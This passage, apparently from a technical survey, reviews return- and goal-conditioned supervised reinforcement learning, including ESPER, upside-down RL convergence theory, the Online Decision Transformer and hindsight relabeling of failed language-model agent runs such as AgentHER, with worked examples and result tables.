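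Ghugare and Geist (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat stitching as a generalization problem, because the policy must handle a state and a goal that never occur together in training. They conclude that supervised methods should not be expected to do this even with very large datasets and models, and they suggest adding artificial training examples. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about scale. In its controlled tests, bootstrapping had an advantage when the task required exact overlaps, but the advantage shrank as tasks became more complex, and larger networks helped methods that don't bootstrap. The tests didn't cover separately trained policy networks, so they are only indirect evidence about imitation, but they suggest that the failure in the A-to-B example is not inevitable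 when a network can recognize that two situations are similar.

### Commanding an average instead of a lucky result

Schmidhuber had proposed in 2019 that agents should receive expected returns as commands, but his simple version handled luck only in the rewards. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found a way to handle luck in what happens next. Their first example is a gambling problem with three actions, which the behavior policy chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the records that earned 1, a third come from this gamble, so a policy commanded to earn 1 gambles a third of the time and averages

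⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

Among the records that earned 1, the gamble always won, so the policy learns from data in which the odds differ from the real ones. Paster and colleagues show that a perfectly trained policy that remembers the whole episode can reliably achieve a commanded outcome if and only if the outcome doesn't depend on luck. That is, given everything the agent has seen and done so far, the next state has the same probabilities in the attempts that achieved the outcome as in all attempts. The outcome "the agent gambled" meets this condition, but "the agent gambled and won" doesn't.

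Their method, ESPER, looks for groups of attempts that pass the test and then uses each group's average return as the command:

1. A network reads each attempt and assigns it to a group. Two other networks use the group label as a clue, one to predict the agent's actions and the other to predict the next states. Training favors groupings that help to predict actions and penalizes those that help to predict next states.
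2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. An outcome-conditioned policy learns to predict the recorded actions, with the average return as its command.

In the gambling problem, training breaks up any group that contains only winning gambles, because such a group would help to predict the result of a gamble. Each remaining group contains one kind of action. The safe action gets the label 1 and the gamble gets −2.5, so a policy commanded to earn 1 chooses the safe action.

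Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a strong player and half from one that only stacked pieces in that column, which wins if the opponent doesn't block them. A win from this gamble looked as good as a skilled win. The other game was 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. They shortened it so that the agent won by making a tile of 128. The table gives average scores over three runs, with simple networks as the policies. The best possible score is 1.

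| Task | Return as command | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer did about as badly as the simple return-conditioned network on gambling and 2048. For Connect Four, the paper's results table gives the Decision Transformer a score of 0.8, but the text gives no more than 0.2. ESPER scored higher than either figure. In 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps didn't help the return-conditioned policy, as the theory predicts, but it brought ESPER's results closer to its commands.

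ESPER doesn't appear to reduce performance when outcomes don't depend on chance. Each attempt can then have its own group, so the group's average return is the return of that attempt. On nine deterministic robot datasets, ESPER averaged about 64 points and the Decision Transformer about 63. ESPER's weakness is its grouping step, which needs a good model of how the environment responds. Its two networks have opposing objectives, which can make them difficult to train, and different runs may find different groupings.

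### Later remedies

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) sorts later improvements to the Decision Transformer by the problem they address, and lists stitching and chance as separate problems.

Yang and colleagues address chance by separating what the agent controls from what it doesn't. They condition the policy on a learned summary of the next 20 steps instead of the return. They train the summary so that, given the history and the current action, it contains no further information about the next reward or state. It can still describe what the agent will do. At test time, the program draws many summaries, estimates the average return for each and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. They prove that the policy then earns the estimated return on average, if training is perfect and the data reflect the environment's true probabilities.

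They also criticize ESPER for ignoring luck in rewards and for merging different behaviors that have the same average return. Their own method came close to the best possible score in the two-action problem where return conditioning favored neither action. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses ice and may slip sideways, their method did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good policy, and clearly better when 70% of the actions in the data were random. They acknowledge that their method doesn't stitch.

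Another option is to keep the return as the command and add a value estimate. In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) first train a critic to predict the mean and spread of the returns that followed each action in the data. They then train the policy both to predict the recorded action and to choose actions whose expected return is close to the command or above it. In the example of the 1% chance of 100 points, the critic would predict a mean return of about 1 for the gamble, so a command of 100 would no longer favor it.

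The critic learns from recorded returns without bootstrapping, so the method is less like Q-learning than it may seem. On the nine D4RL robot datasets, it averaged 82.4, compared with 77.7 for the researchers' own run of the Decision Transformer, and it followed commands more closely. The biggest gain was on mediocre data from a hopping robot, from 67.5 to 96.9. However, the researchers tuned the critic's influence for individual tasks, which is hard to do with only recorded data.

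Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address stitching in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* by replacing the rule that the command falls by the reward just received. At each step, they command the highest return that any record achieved from the current state. In the example with A and B, an agent that starts at A with a command of 0 gets a new command of 1 when it reaches B, then follows the records that lead to the goal. They prove that this policy is never worse than the best policy under an ordinary consistent command. The proof relies on a result for deterministic environments.

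With this method, the agent takes each new opportunity when it reaches it but doesn't plan ahead. If A also had a path with an immediate reward of 0.5, the agent would take it and never reach B. Liu and colleagues propose relabeling the data in several passes. Each pass replaces a step's return with its reward plus the best return known from the next state, if that sum is higher than the return the record itself achieved. After H − 1 passes, the policy is the best one the data can support in a deterministic environment. This closes the theoretical gap with value-based methods by using a label almost the same as the Q-learning target, though it comes from recorded or previously relabeled returns instead of a changing network.

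In their experiments, commanding the highest recorded return raised a simple network's average on the nine robot datasets from 58.2 to 66.9, and the Decision Transformer's from 74.7 to 76.4. Adding Q-values to the policy's training raised the average to 85. The difference was larger in a medium-sized maze that an ant robot had to cross, where every version without Q-values succeeded less than 4% of the time, compared with about 50% with Q-values. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also adds an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal and trains the policy to maximize it. So the methods that stitch well in practice have mostly reintroduced value estimates.

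Fixing one problem can also make the other worse. In a stochastic environment, the highest return recorded from a state may be due to luck, and a method that always commands that return will favor gambles. Liu and colleagues say that their target policy can be arbitrarily bad in such environments, and that fixing this within return conditioning is an open theoretical problem.

### How much chance real tasks contain

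Supporters of these methods can reply that the examples above are artificial. Brandfonbrener and colleagues themselves write that many real tasks meet their theorem's conditions, and that return conditioning is an excellent practical choice for those tasks because it is much simpler than value-based methods. The theorem also allows random starting states, so an environment can still be deterministic if a robot finds its objects in a different place each time.

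Text generation fits especially well, because when a language model writes a word, the new state is always the old text with that word added. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines the training of language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. It notes that most practical tasks of this kind are deterministic, such as math problems with an automatic checker and code that has to pass fixed tests. In these tasks, an answer that passed once will pass again, so ε is 0 and the examples about lucky gambles don't apply.

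Coverage remains a problem, however. If a model succeeds at a task only once in a million attempts, its data will contain few successes to imitate, and small imitation errors will matter more. Wang and colleagues point out that such errors behave much like chance, since an aggressive action may have led to a high return only because the agent followed it with steps that the trained policy can't reliably repeat. This could happen in a long proof where one mistake invalidates the result, even if the checker is deterministic.

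The reply is also weaker for tasks that involve other people or live systems. Paster and colleagues name conversation and driving as realistic tasks with a lot of chance, and expect other agents to be its largest source. They argue that standard benchmarks hide the problem because nearly all of them are close to deterministic. Some random environments can still be handled. A simulated tool, for instance, can draw its random numbers in advance, so its answers are fixed once those numbers are known. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* covers this case but excludes live tools, whose answers may change between training and use. When an agent books flights or negotiates with a customer, its success often depends partly on what someone else did, and its record of success does not show how often the same words would have failed.

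## 2022 to 2025: whether repeating the procedure converges

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether it helps to repeat relabeling and imitation over many rounds, using the trained policy to gather new data under many commands each time. Ghosh and colleagues found that it helped, but Emmons and colleagues roughly matched their results with a single round on random data. Theory from 2022 onward partly explains the difference. Repetition is safe in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one even a single round can make an optimal policy worse.

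### One round applied to the best policy

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* contains an example with one state and one decision, small enough to work out by hand. Action 1 leads to goal A with probability 0.6 and to goal B with probability 0.4, and action 2 does the reverse. The agent receives each command equally often. The best policy takes action 1 when the command is A and action 2 when it is B, and it succeeds 60% of the time under either command. The procedure starts from this policy, so training can at best preserve it.

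On average, 1,000 attempts give these records:

| Action | Attempts | Ended at A | Ended at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Action 2 | 500 | 200 | 300 |

After relabeling, the examples for command A are the 500 attempts that ended at A. Of these, 300 used action 1 and 200 used action 2. When the command is A, the new policy therefore takes action 1 only 60% of the time, and it succeeds with probability

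0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The same is true for B. A coin flip would succeed half the time, so one round has removed four fifths of the policy's advantage over chance.

Further rounds change nothing. The new policy takes action 1 in 60% of attempts with command A and 40% of attempts with command B, which makes half of all attempts, so the next table is the same as the first. More data or a larger network would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact proportions. Other starting policies also end up at 0.52 as long as they sometimes take each action, though they may need many rounds. In the paper's title, "diverge" means that the policy settles on something worse than the best policy, not that it fluctuates or blows up.

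The damage is small when the environment is nearly deterministic. If each action reaches its usual goal with probability 0.99, one round lowers the success rate from 0.99 to 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. In general, if that probability is p, the loss is

(2p − 1)(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 1, and also when p is ½, because the two actions are then interchangeable. It is largest when p is 0.75, where success drops to 0.625.

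The outcome is more lopsided when one command is given more often than the other. Suppose the agent gets command A nine times out of ten and again starts from the best policy, with the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 use action 1, and 360 of those end at B. The other 100 use action 2, and 60 of those end at B. Six out of seven examples for command B therefore show action 1, which is the wrong action for that command.

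| Policy | Success under command A | Success under command B |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| After one round | 0.586 | 0.429 |
| After two rounds | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| After many rounds | approaches 0.600 | approaches 0.400 |

The agent gradually comes to choose action 1 under both commands, and when commanded to reach B, it ends up doing worse than a coin flip. With these probabilities, this happens whenever A makes up more than 60% of the commands.

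### An averaging step and an improvement step

Eysenbach and colleagues explain such losses by splitting each round in two. By Bayes' rule, imitation multiplies the behavior policy's probability for each action by the chance that the commanded outcome followed. When the procedure repeats, the behavior policy is the previous outcome-conditioned policy, pooled over all the commands it was given. One round therefore consists of an averaging step,

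β(action | state) = sum over commands of P(command | state) × β(action | state, command),

and an improvement step,

π(action | state, command) ∝ β(action | state) × Q(state, action, command).

β is the old policy and π the new one. P(command | state) is how often the agent was following that command when it was in that state. Q is the Q-value of the action under the pooled policy, with a reward for bringing about the commanded outcome.

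The improvement step never makes the pooled policy worse, because reweighting changes its average Q-value from E[Q] to E[Q²]/E[Q], which is at least as large. In the example, the pooled policy is a coin flip with a success rate of 0.5, and reweighting raises that rate to 0.26/0.5 = 0.52. But before averaging, the agent's policy under each command had a success rate of 0.6. Averaging lowered the success rate by 0.10, and the improvement step recovered 0.02.

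Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has one state, two equally common tasks and a continuous range of actions. One round lowers the returns by about 13%. They use examples like this to prove that the trained policy can fall short of the best one, that it can be worse than the policy that gathered the data, and that repeating the procedure can lower the success rate in every round. The falling success rate for command B in the table above is an example of the last result.

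These proofs show that failures can occur but don't show that they are common. The effect of the averaging step depends on how the commands overlap. If different commands take the agent through different states, there is nothing to average. If they call for similar actions, averaging makes the estimates less noisy by combining more examples of the same behavior. Averaging does harm when commands call for different actions in the same state, which is more likely when the commands vary widely or the environment is stochastic. By this reasoning, upside-down reinforcement learning should be harmed less than goal-conditioned supervised learning. It draws its commands from a narrow band of high returns, so the policies it averages are probably similar.

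### Removing the average

The easiest remedy is to use only one command while gathering data. If the user cares only about reaching A, the agent can always try to reach A, and then the pooled policy and the policy for A are the same. If the agent starts by choosing either action with equal probability, the odds of taking action 1 grow by a factor of 1.5 in each round. The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.52 and then 0.54, passes 0.59 after eight rounds and approaches 0.60. With exact updates, this always leads to the best policy for the chosen outcome. The procedure is then equivalent to reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates actions in proportion to the reward that followed.

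An agent that has to obey several commands needs a different solution. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second policy, π_N, that predicts the recorded actions without seeing the command, and then combine three policies:

new policy ∝ π(action | state, command) / π_N(action | state) × β(action | state, command).

The division cancels the pooled policy and leaves a quantity proportional to the Q-value. In the first example, the ratio under command A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for action 1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for action 2. Multiplying by the old policy for A, which always took action 1, leaves that policy unchanged, so the agent keeps its 60%. Starting from a coin flip, the odds of the better action grow by a factor of 1.5 per round under both commands. The method therefore does estimate values, by comparing two imitators rather than by bootstrapping. To choose an action, the program draws several candidates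 from the old policy and picks one at random, weighted by the ratio.

Tasks with many steps need another change before the guarantee holds. The ratio reflects what happens if the pooled policy continues after the first action, although the agent will actually continue under a specific command. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore keep a relabeled attempt only if the old policy would have been about as likely to produce it under the new command as under the original one. The ratio of the two probabilities has to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If states, actions and tasks are finite and every round of training fits perfectly, the success measure eventually comes within

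2γε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible, where γ is the discount factor and the measure runs from 0 to 1.

With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 19,800 times ε, so it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00005. Few relabeled attempts would pass such a strict filter once the policy had learned to respond to its commands. The main experiments didn't use the filter. Filtering did no harm in a separate test on the four-rooms task, but the guarantee covers a stricter algorithm than the one that produced most of the results.

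In the smallest experiment, with three actions and three tasks, repeated imitation found the best policy for one task and ended up worse than it started on the other two. The corrected version found the best policy for all three. The next experiment used a grid with two goals, one commanded nine times as often as the other. Plain imitation learned nearly the best route to the common goal but not to the rare one, whose examples were mostly moves toward the common goal. The corrected version learned both.

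On the five tasks from Ghosh and colleagues, the correction brought a median gain of only 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues then made the tasks less balanced. The median gain was 149% when the data came from a policy that took a deliberately inferior action 95% of the time, and 62% when the goals came from a restricted range. They suggest that the original tasks may have been accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform. The 149% gain is weak evidence about repetition, however, because that experiment used one fixed dataset. It shows the benefit of removing the bias of the policy that gathered the data. The experiment with restricted goals did gather new data as it went.

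They also asked whether every attempt should count as a success at something. In a test where an agent learned to move left or right along a line, they either labeled every square as a success for one direction or labeled only the outermost squares, which discarded many attempts. Discarding attempts gave worse policies when data were scarce but better ones when data were plentiful. Cloning only the best attempts had shown the same pattern on the robot and Atari datasets.

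### Why more rounds don't repair the policy

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* also proves a general negative result that goes beyond the 0.6 example. Suppose two commands have different best actions in the same state, and either action can lead to either outcome by luck. A policy that is optimal for both commands takes both actions, so the pooled data contain both. Some successes under each command then come from the wrong action, and imitation gives that action some probability. After one more round, the policy is no longer optimal for either command.

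Repetition can't prevent this, because every round pools the data again. The lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues proved doesn't rule it out. Keeping the data from earlier rounds, as their algorithm does, wouldn't help in the 0.6 example either, because each round contributes the same even split of actions.

### Treating the command as part of the state

After the counterexamples of 2022, it was unclear why these methods had worked as well as they did. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, including Schmidhuber and Srivastava, addressed that question in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They reason that many stochastic environments in practice are deterministic ones with a little noise, and they study how far the guarantees for deterministic environments carry over, without proposing a remedy.

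The analysis begins by making the command part of the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. An extended state (s, h, g) contains the environment's state s, the number of steps left h and the goal g. After each step, h falls by one and g stays the same. When h reaches 0, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 otherwise. To command a return, the designer includes the reward earned so far in the state and sets a target total as the goal. The value of an extended state is then the probability of fulfilling the command from there.

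Standard algorithms with convergence guarantees could solve this process, but relabeling and imitation follow a different rule. In round n + 1, the probability of an action is its share among all recorded stretches of h steps that began in s and ended at g:

πₙ₊₁(a | s, h, g) = P(first action was a | began in s, lasted h steps, ended at g).

Štrupl and colleagues assume that states and actions are finite and that the policy matches this probability exactly, as if it had unlimited data and a perfect network. They also assume a fixed mix of commands and only new data in each round. In this framework, goal-conditioned supervised learning is a version with a fixed time limit, and the Decision Transformer amounts to a single round on recorded data.

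Writing the rule out shows what the averaging step does in longer tasks. The weight of action a under the command (h, g) is a sum over every command (h′, g′) with at least h steps left. Each term is the product of

- how often the agent was following (h′, g′) when it was in s,
- the probability that it took a under that command, and
- the chance that a, followed by more actions under that command, led to g after h steps.

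A policy for a short trip therefore learns from parts of longer trips to other places. This supplies a lot of data, but the data includes actions that the agent chose for other reasons.

If the learner keeps only the stretches that ran to the end of the episode and achieved their own command, the sum shrinks to one term, and the new policy is proportional to the old policy times its Q-value. This is reward-weighted regression again, which always converges to an optimal policy but learns more slowly because it discards every attempt that missed its goal. Relabeling lets the agent learn from those attempts, but it also causes the averaging.

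Štrupl and colleagues apply this to the 2019 storage rule, which keeps the episodes with the highest returns. Suppose the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and every training example runs to the end of its episode. Then the store gradually fills with successes, the agent always gets the command 1, and the procedure becomes the version that converges. But the rule can do harm when high returns are unlikely even with the best actions, failed attempts at them end in very low returns, and moderate returns are easy to get. Keeping the best episodes can then steer the agent away from the moderate option, which has the higher average return.

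### Deterministic environments and environments close to them

In a deterministic environment, a single round is enough. Štrupl and colleagues prove that if the first policy gives every action some chance, every later policy achieves with certainty any achievable command, as long as the extended state can come up in training. Because the same actions always have the same results, an action that once led to g in h steps can do so again. Every recorded success therefore shows a correct first action, whatever the agent was trying to do, and an action that cannot lead to g in h steps never appears among the examples. Averaging may change how often the policy picks each correct action, but it never adds a wrong one.

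They then ask how much of this still holds when the environment is slightly noisy. They measure the distance δ from a deterministic environment by adding up the differences in the probabilities of the possible next states, using the state and action where the total is largest. If the least reliable action leads to the wrong state 1% of the time, δ is 0.02. They prove that for any fixed number of rounds and any tolerance, a small enough δ keeps the success rate within that tolerance of the best possible. In the version of the two-goal example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is less than one percentage point.

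The theorem doesn't establish how small δ has to be, or whether it must shrink as the rounds add up. In an experiment, an agent moved among three positions on a ring, with various noise levels and starting policies. The success rate rose over the rounds when there was little noise and fell when there was a lot. In one run with δ = 0.25, where an action could have an unintended result about one time in eight, the success rate rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. The best results tended to come in roughly the first to third round. Štrupl and colleagues write that this raises doubts about whether repeating the procedure makes sense.

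### Policies that jump

The proof is harder than the result suggests because, from the second round on, a slight change in the environment can change the policies abruptly. Two sequences of environments can approach the same environment from different directions while their policies converge to different probabilities.

A small change to the two-goal example shows one way this can happen. Action 1 still reaches A with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise end at B. But half the commands now ask for A and half ask for C, which neither action can reach. The data have no examples for C, so suppose the policy chooses at random under that command. If just one of the actions is then given a one-in-a-million chance of reaching C, every example for C in unlimited data shows that action, so the agent always takes it when told to reach C. In the second round, those attempts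 make up half of the pooled data and change the policy for A.

| Which action can reach C | Success under command A after two rounds |
|---|---|
| Action 1, once in a million | 0.57 |
| Neither | 0.53 |
| Action 2, once in a million | 0.48 |

A nearly impossible event moves the success rate by several percentage points, because the policy copies proportions among successes regardless of how rare those successes are. With limited data, a real agent would probably never see C, and its behavior under that command would then depend on how its network extrapolates.

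In a deterministic environment, the same mechanism can only change the mix of correct actions. If both actions always reached A, the policy for A could still swing between them, but it would succeed either way. This is why Štrupl and colleagues can prove that success rates change smoothly near deterministic environments even though the policies do not. Near some stochastic environments, the success rate can also jump.

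### After many rounds

Nobody has proved that the policies converge in general. Štrupl and colleagues therefore study the policies that the sequence keeps returning close to, which always exist, and can show in two special cases that these are near-optimal when the noise is small.

In the first, every extended state that matters, meaning one that the agent can encounter and from which the deterministic version of the environment allows success, also has some chance of being a starting point. Let x be the probability that the policy takes a correct action. The next round then gives at least

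x / (x + γ), with γ = w / (r × k).

Here γ is not a discount factor. The variable w is the highest chance that a wrong action achieves the command by luck, r is the lowest chance that a correct action achieves it, and k is the lowest share of the relevant data that the agent gathered while following that command. The formula comes from comparing the weight of the examples of correct actions, which is at least r × k × x, with the weight of the examples of wrong actions, which is at most w.

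If γ is 0.1 and the policy starts with a 20% chance of a correct action, the guaranteed minimum for that chance rises to 67% after one round, 87% after two and 90% after three. The limit is 1 − γ for any starting policy. Each later round multiplies the remaining gap by about γ, so convergence is faster when there is less noise.

In the two-goal example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the policy takes the right action about 98% of the time, and the true figure is 99%. In the 0.6 version, γ is greater than 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

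The guarantee weakens quickly in larger problems, as Štrupl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose commands last up to 10 steps and there are 100 equally likely combinations of starting state and command. Their estimate of k is then about 0.00018, and γ stays below 1 only if each action has an unintended outcome less than about once in 55,000 tries. They attribute this to their crude estimate of k, so the method may do much better than the bound suggests.

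The condition on starting points also rules out many ordinary tasks. On the strip of five squares, the block always starts on square 3 with two pushes left. The situation "square 4, one push left, command 5" arises only in the middle of an episode, so the first case doesn't apply.

The second special case requires the deterministic version of the environment to have only one optimal policy. The strip doesn't meet this condition either, because pushing left and then right brings the block back to square 3, and so does pushing right and then left. When several policies are equally good, the agent's data can shift among them from round to round, and Štrupl and colleagues cannot bound how much this changes which states and commands the agent encounters. They leave the general case open, so for an ordinary noisy task their results cover any fixed number of rounds but not an unlimited number.

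### The Online Decision Transformer

The guarantee for unlimited rounds becomes general if the policy always keeps some randomness. The Online Decision Transformer, a 2022 successor to the Decision Transformer, has a feature of this kind. The original model learned once from recorded data, but its successor can keep learning from its own attempts, which it relabels with the returns they earned.

The original model predicted a single action and was trained to reduce the squared error, while its successor predicts a probability for each action and is trained to raise the probability of the recorded ones. The successor also uses entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Without this, a policy that imitates its own attempts could become nearly certain of one action and stop trying others.

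Štrupl and colleagues approximate this with a simpler rule. After each round, they mix the imitated policy with a small share of purely random choices:

new policy = (1 − ε) × imitated policy + ε × random policy.

For this version, they prove that the long-run policies and success rates depend continuously on the environment near deterministic environments, without either special condition. Presumably the random share keeps every action at some minimum weight in the data, so no correct action can disappear through drift.

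However, if 1% of choices are random, about 40% of 50-step episodes contain at least one random choice, so ε also has to be small for the agent to perform well. The analysis only approximates the real algorithm. It uses a fixed random share instead of a reward for varied choices, and it leaves out the store of past attempts and the transformer's errors.

Adding randomness to the policy also doesn't solve the problem when the environment is far from deterministic. In the two-goal example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the pooled data would still contain both actions equally often. With ε at 0.1, the policy would take the right action 59% of the time instead of 60%, and its success rate would settle at about 0.518 instead of 0.52.

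## 2023 to 2026: relabeling the failed runs of language-model agents and robots

When the command is a position or a score, a program can read the achieved outcome directly from the record of the run. But when the command is a sentence, the record does not show which sentence the run fulfilled. An agent that fails to find a flight to Oslo for under $200 may still have found the cheapest fare on Tuesday, compared three airlines or opened a travel site. Almost any run satisfies some instruction, but relabeling the run requires writing that instruction and checking that the run satisfies it. By 2026, researchers were using language models for both tasks.

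Relabeling a run with a new instruction allows errors that can't occur when the new goal is a position. The instruction may describe the run falsely, be so easy that the agent learns nothing from the run, or be unlike anything a user would write.

### Right answers and ratings as instructions

The first attempts avoided open-ended instructions. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) treated a language model as a goal-conditioned policy, with the instruction as the goal, the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. The model first answers training questions. A script then compares each final answer with the known one and replaces the instruction with one that fits the result. The model trains on these new pairs by ordinary supervised learning. They suggest that, with a learned scoring model, the new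 instruction could be a request for an answer that ranks at about 75% of the training data, which is a commanded return in words.

The obvious alternative to relabeling is filtering, which keeps the correct answers, imitates them and discards the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 12 reasoning tasks, using one of Google's FLAN-T5 models. Its average score was 27% before training, 35% after reinforcement learning with PPO, 56% after filtering and 68% after relabeling. Three tasks account for about three quarters of relabeling's lead over filtering, which averaged 4 points on the other nine. The relabeling method also includes extra training terms, one of which keeps the model's outputs varied. Without that term, the model's score on a logic task fell from 91.7% to 48.3%, well below the 86.7% for filtering. Part of the lead may therefore come from these additions rather than from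 relabeling.

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) used people's ratings as the command. A typical training text contains a question, the word "Bad" with the answer raters liked less, and the word "Good" with the answer they preferred. The model learns to predict the answers, and after training a user adds "Good" to a question to get a good answer. Because the two answers are often so similar that the model could copy the first, training hides up to 5% of the earlier words.

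In tests on summaries, 75 hired raters preferred this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback by 45% to 31%; the rest were ties. They preferred it to imitating only the good answers by 44% to 28%. They also preferred it, by 42% to 30%, to a simpler version in which the model sees a rating but no second answer to compare. The similar margins suggest, indirectly, that a rating alone added little to imitating only the good answers, much as a commanded return had added little to cloning the best attempts on simulated robots.

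### AgentHER stage by stage

Neither method had to work out what a long run of actions had accomplished. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, attempts this for agents that browse websites and call online tools. The system never runs the agent again. It leaves the recorded actions unchanged and replaces only the request, in four stages:

1. **Sorting the failures.** Keyword rules or a language model assign each failed run a type, such as an incomplete task or a tool error, and a weight for how sound it was. The system discards runs with no useful observations and runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
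2. **Summarizing the outcome.** A language model lists the facts the run established, using only what the observations support.
3. **Writing and checking a request.** The model GPT-4o mini writes a new request that the run would fulfill, with a confidence score. The request should sound natural and be about as complex as the original. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares it with the full run. The system accepts the request if both scores reach 0.5, and otherwise tries again, up to three times in all.
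4. **Packaging.** The accepted pairs become training data.

A fallback rule weakens the third stage. If no attempt passes both checks, the system can keep a request that the first model rated at 0.4 or more, even though the second model never approved it.

AgentHER's last stage produces two kinds of data. The first is for imitation, where the model learns to produce the recorded run when given the new request. The second is for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one example over another. The favored example is the run under its new request, and the other is the same run under its original request. So AgentHER belongs with the imitation methods, but it also uses some of the evidence that the run did not do what the user wanted, which plain imitation discards. Without the preference pairs, success on web tasks fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

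Ding collected the runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model chosen to produce varied failures. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping, forum and software-project websites, supplied 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones. The system turned 2,144 of the failures into accepted pairs. Writing and checking them cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes. ToolBench, where agents call online services, supplied 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful runs. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks outside the training data.

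| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Runs that passed a confidence filter, not relabeled | 16.9% | 59.8% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successful runs plus a memory of reusable workflows | 22.4% | 66.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% | 72.6% |

GPT-4o and two other models gained 7.6 to 10.7 points over training on successes alone. Runs that were incomplete or broke one of the user's conditions helped most, while runs in which a tool crashed left little to relabel.

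Ding also repeated the procedure, using the trained model to collect the next batch of failures. Success rose to 27.9% in the second round and 28.2% in the third, while the share of failures that the system could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. The failures of better agents are apparently harder to reuse, which matters for current agents because they are far stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### How much of the gain comes from the new requests

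The ablations on WebArena, again with the 7-billion-parameter model, help separate the effect of relabeling from that of more data. The last column shows the share of accepted requests that human raters judged invalid.

| Version | Success | Invalid requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| No second model to check requests | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| No weighting by how flawed the run was | 25.0% | 4.3% |
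| No confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Random requests | 20.4% | not rated |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | not applicable |

Training on runs paired with random requests still beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points, nearly a third of the total gain of 8.7 points. A model may learn from such runs how the websites work or how to format its actions. Matching the request to the run accounts for the other 6.1 points. The second model, the most elaborate safeguard, added only 0.8 points, while the simple confidence threshold added 4.2.

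Filtering alone did not explain the result, since training on the filtered runs did slightly worse than training on successes alone. But the success-only set had just 500 runs on WebArena, so the comparison doesn't show whether 2,000 more successes would have done as well as 2,144 relabeled failures. Those successes would certainly take more work to collect, which is the practical case for relabeling. With only half of the successes, a version of AgentHER without the second model matched training on all of them.

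### Requests that the run did not fulfill

To measure label quality, three doctoral students rated a sample of relabeled runs without seeing the original requests. They judged whether each run was a correct and complete demonstration of its new request, but not whether a real user would make that request or whether it was too easy. They rated 97.1% of the accepted pairs of request and run valid on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. They also rated more than a third of the rejected pairs valid, so the filter discards some good data.

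One of Ding's two examples looks like a mistake that the checks missed. The user wanted a list of the open issues that had not changed for 30 days in a software project, with their labels. The agent retrieved 11 open issues, selected the 8 that had changed within 30 days, and reported that there were 8 open issues, all recent, and none stale. By these numbers, three issues were stale, and the agent had selected the wrong group. The new request was for a list of all the user's open issues, with labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11. But the agent's final report mentioned only 8 and, as Ding describes it, gave no list. A model that imitates this run learns to answer a request for a complete list with a count of only some of the issues.

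The second example shows how a new request can become too easy. The user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open after 9 pm on Sundays, but none existed. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. According to the explanation for accepting it, the missing conditions are "satisfied vacuously" because the new request doesn't contain them. The explanation also relies on a rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't show that the restaurant was the best-rated.

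When a run fails because the agent broke a condition of the task, as in 31% of the WebArena failures, the natural way to relabel it is to drop that condition. The resulting examples can teach an agent to search and compare, but not to handle the condition it got wrong or to tell a user that nothing meets it.

### Scoring a robot's attempts against a new instruction

The other main option is to pass the relabeled run to a reward-based learner, as hindsight experience replay did in 2017. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a sentence into movements.

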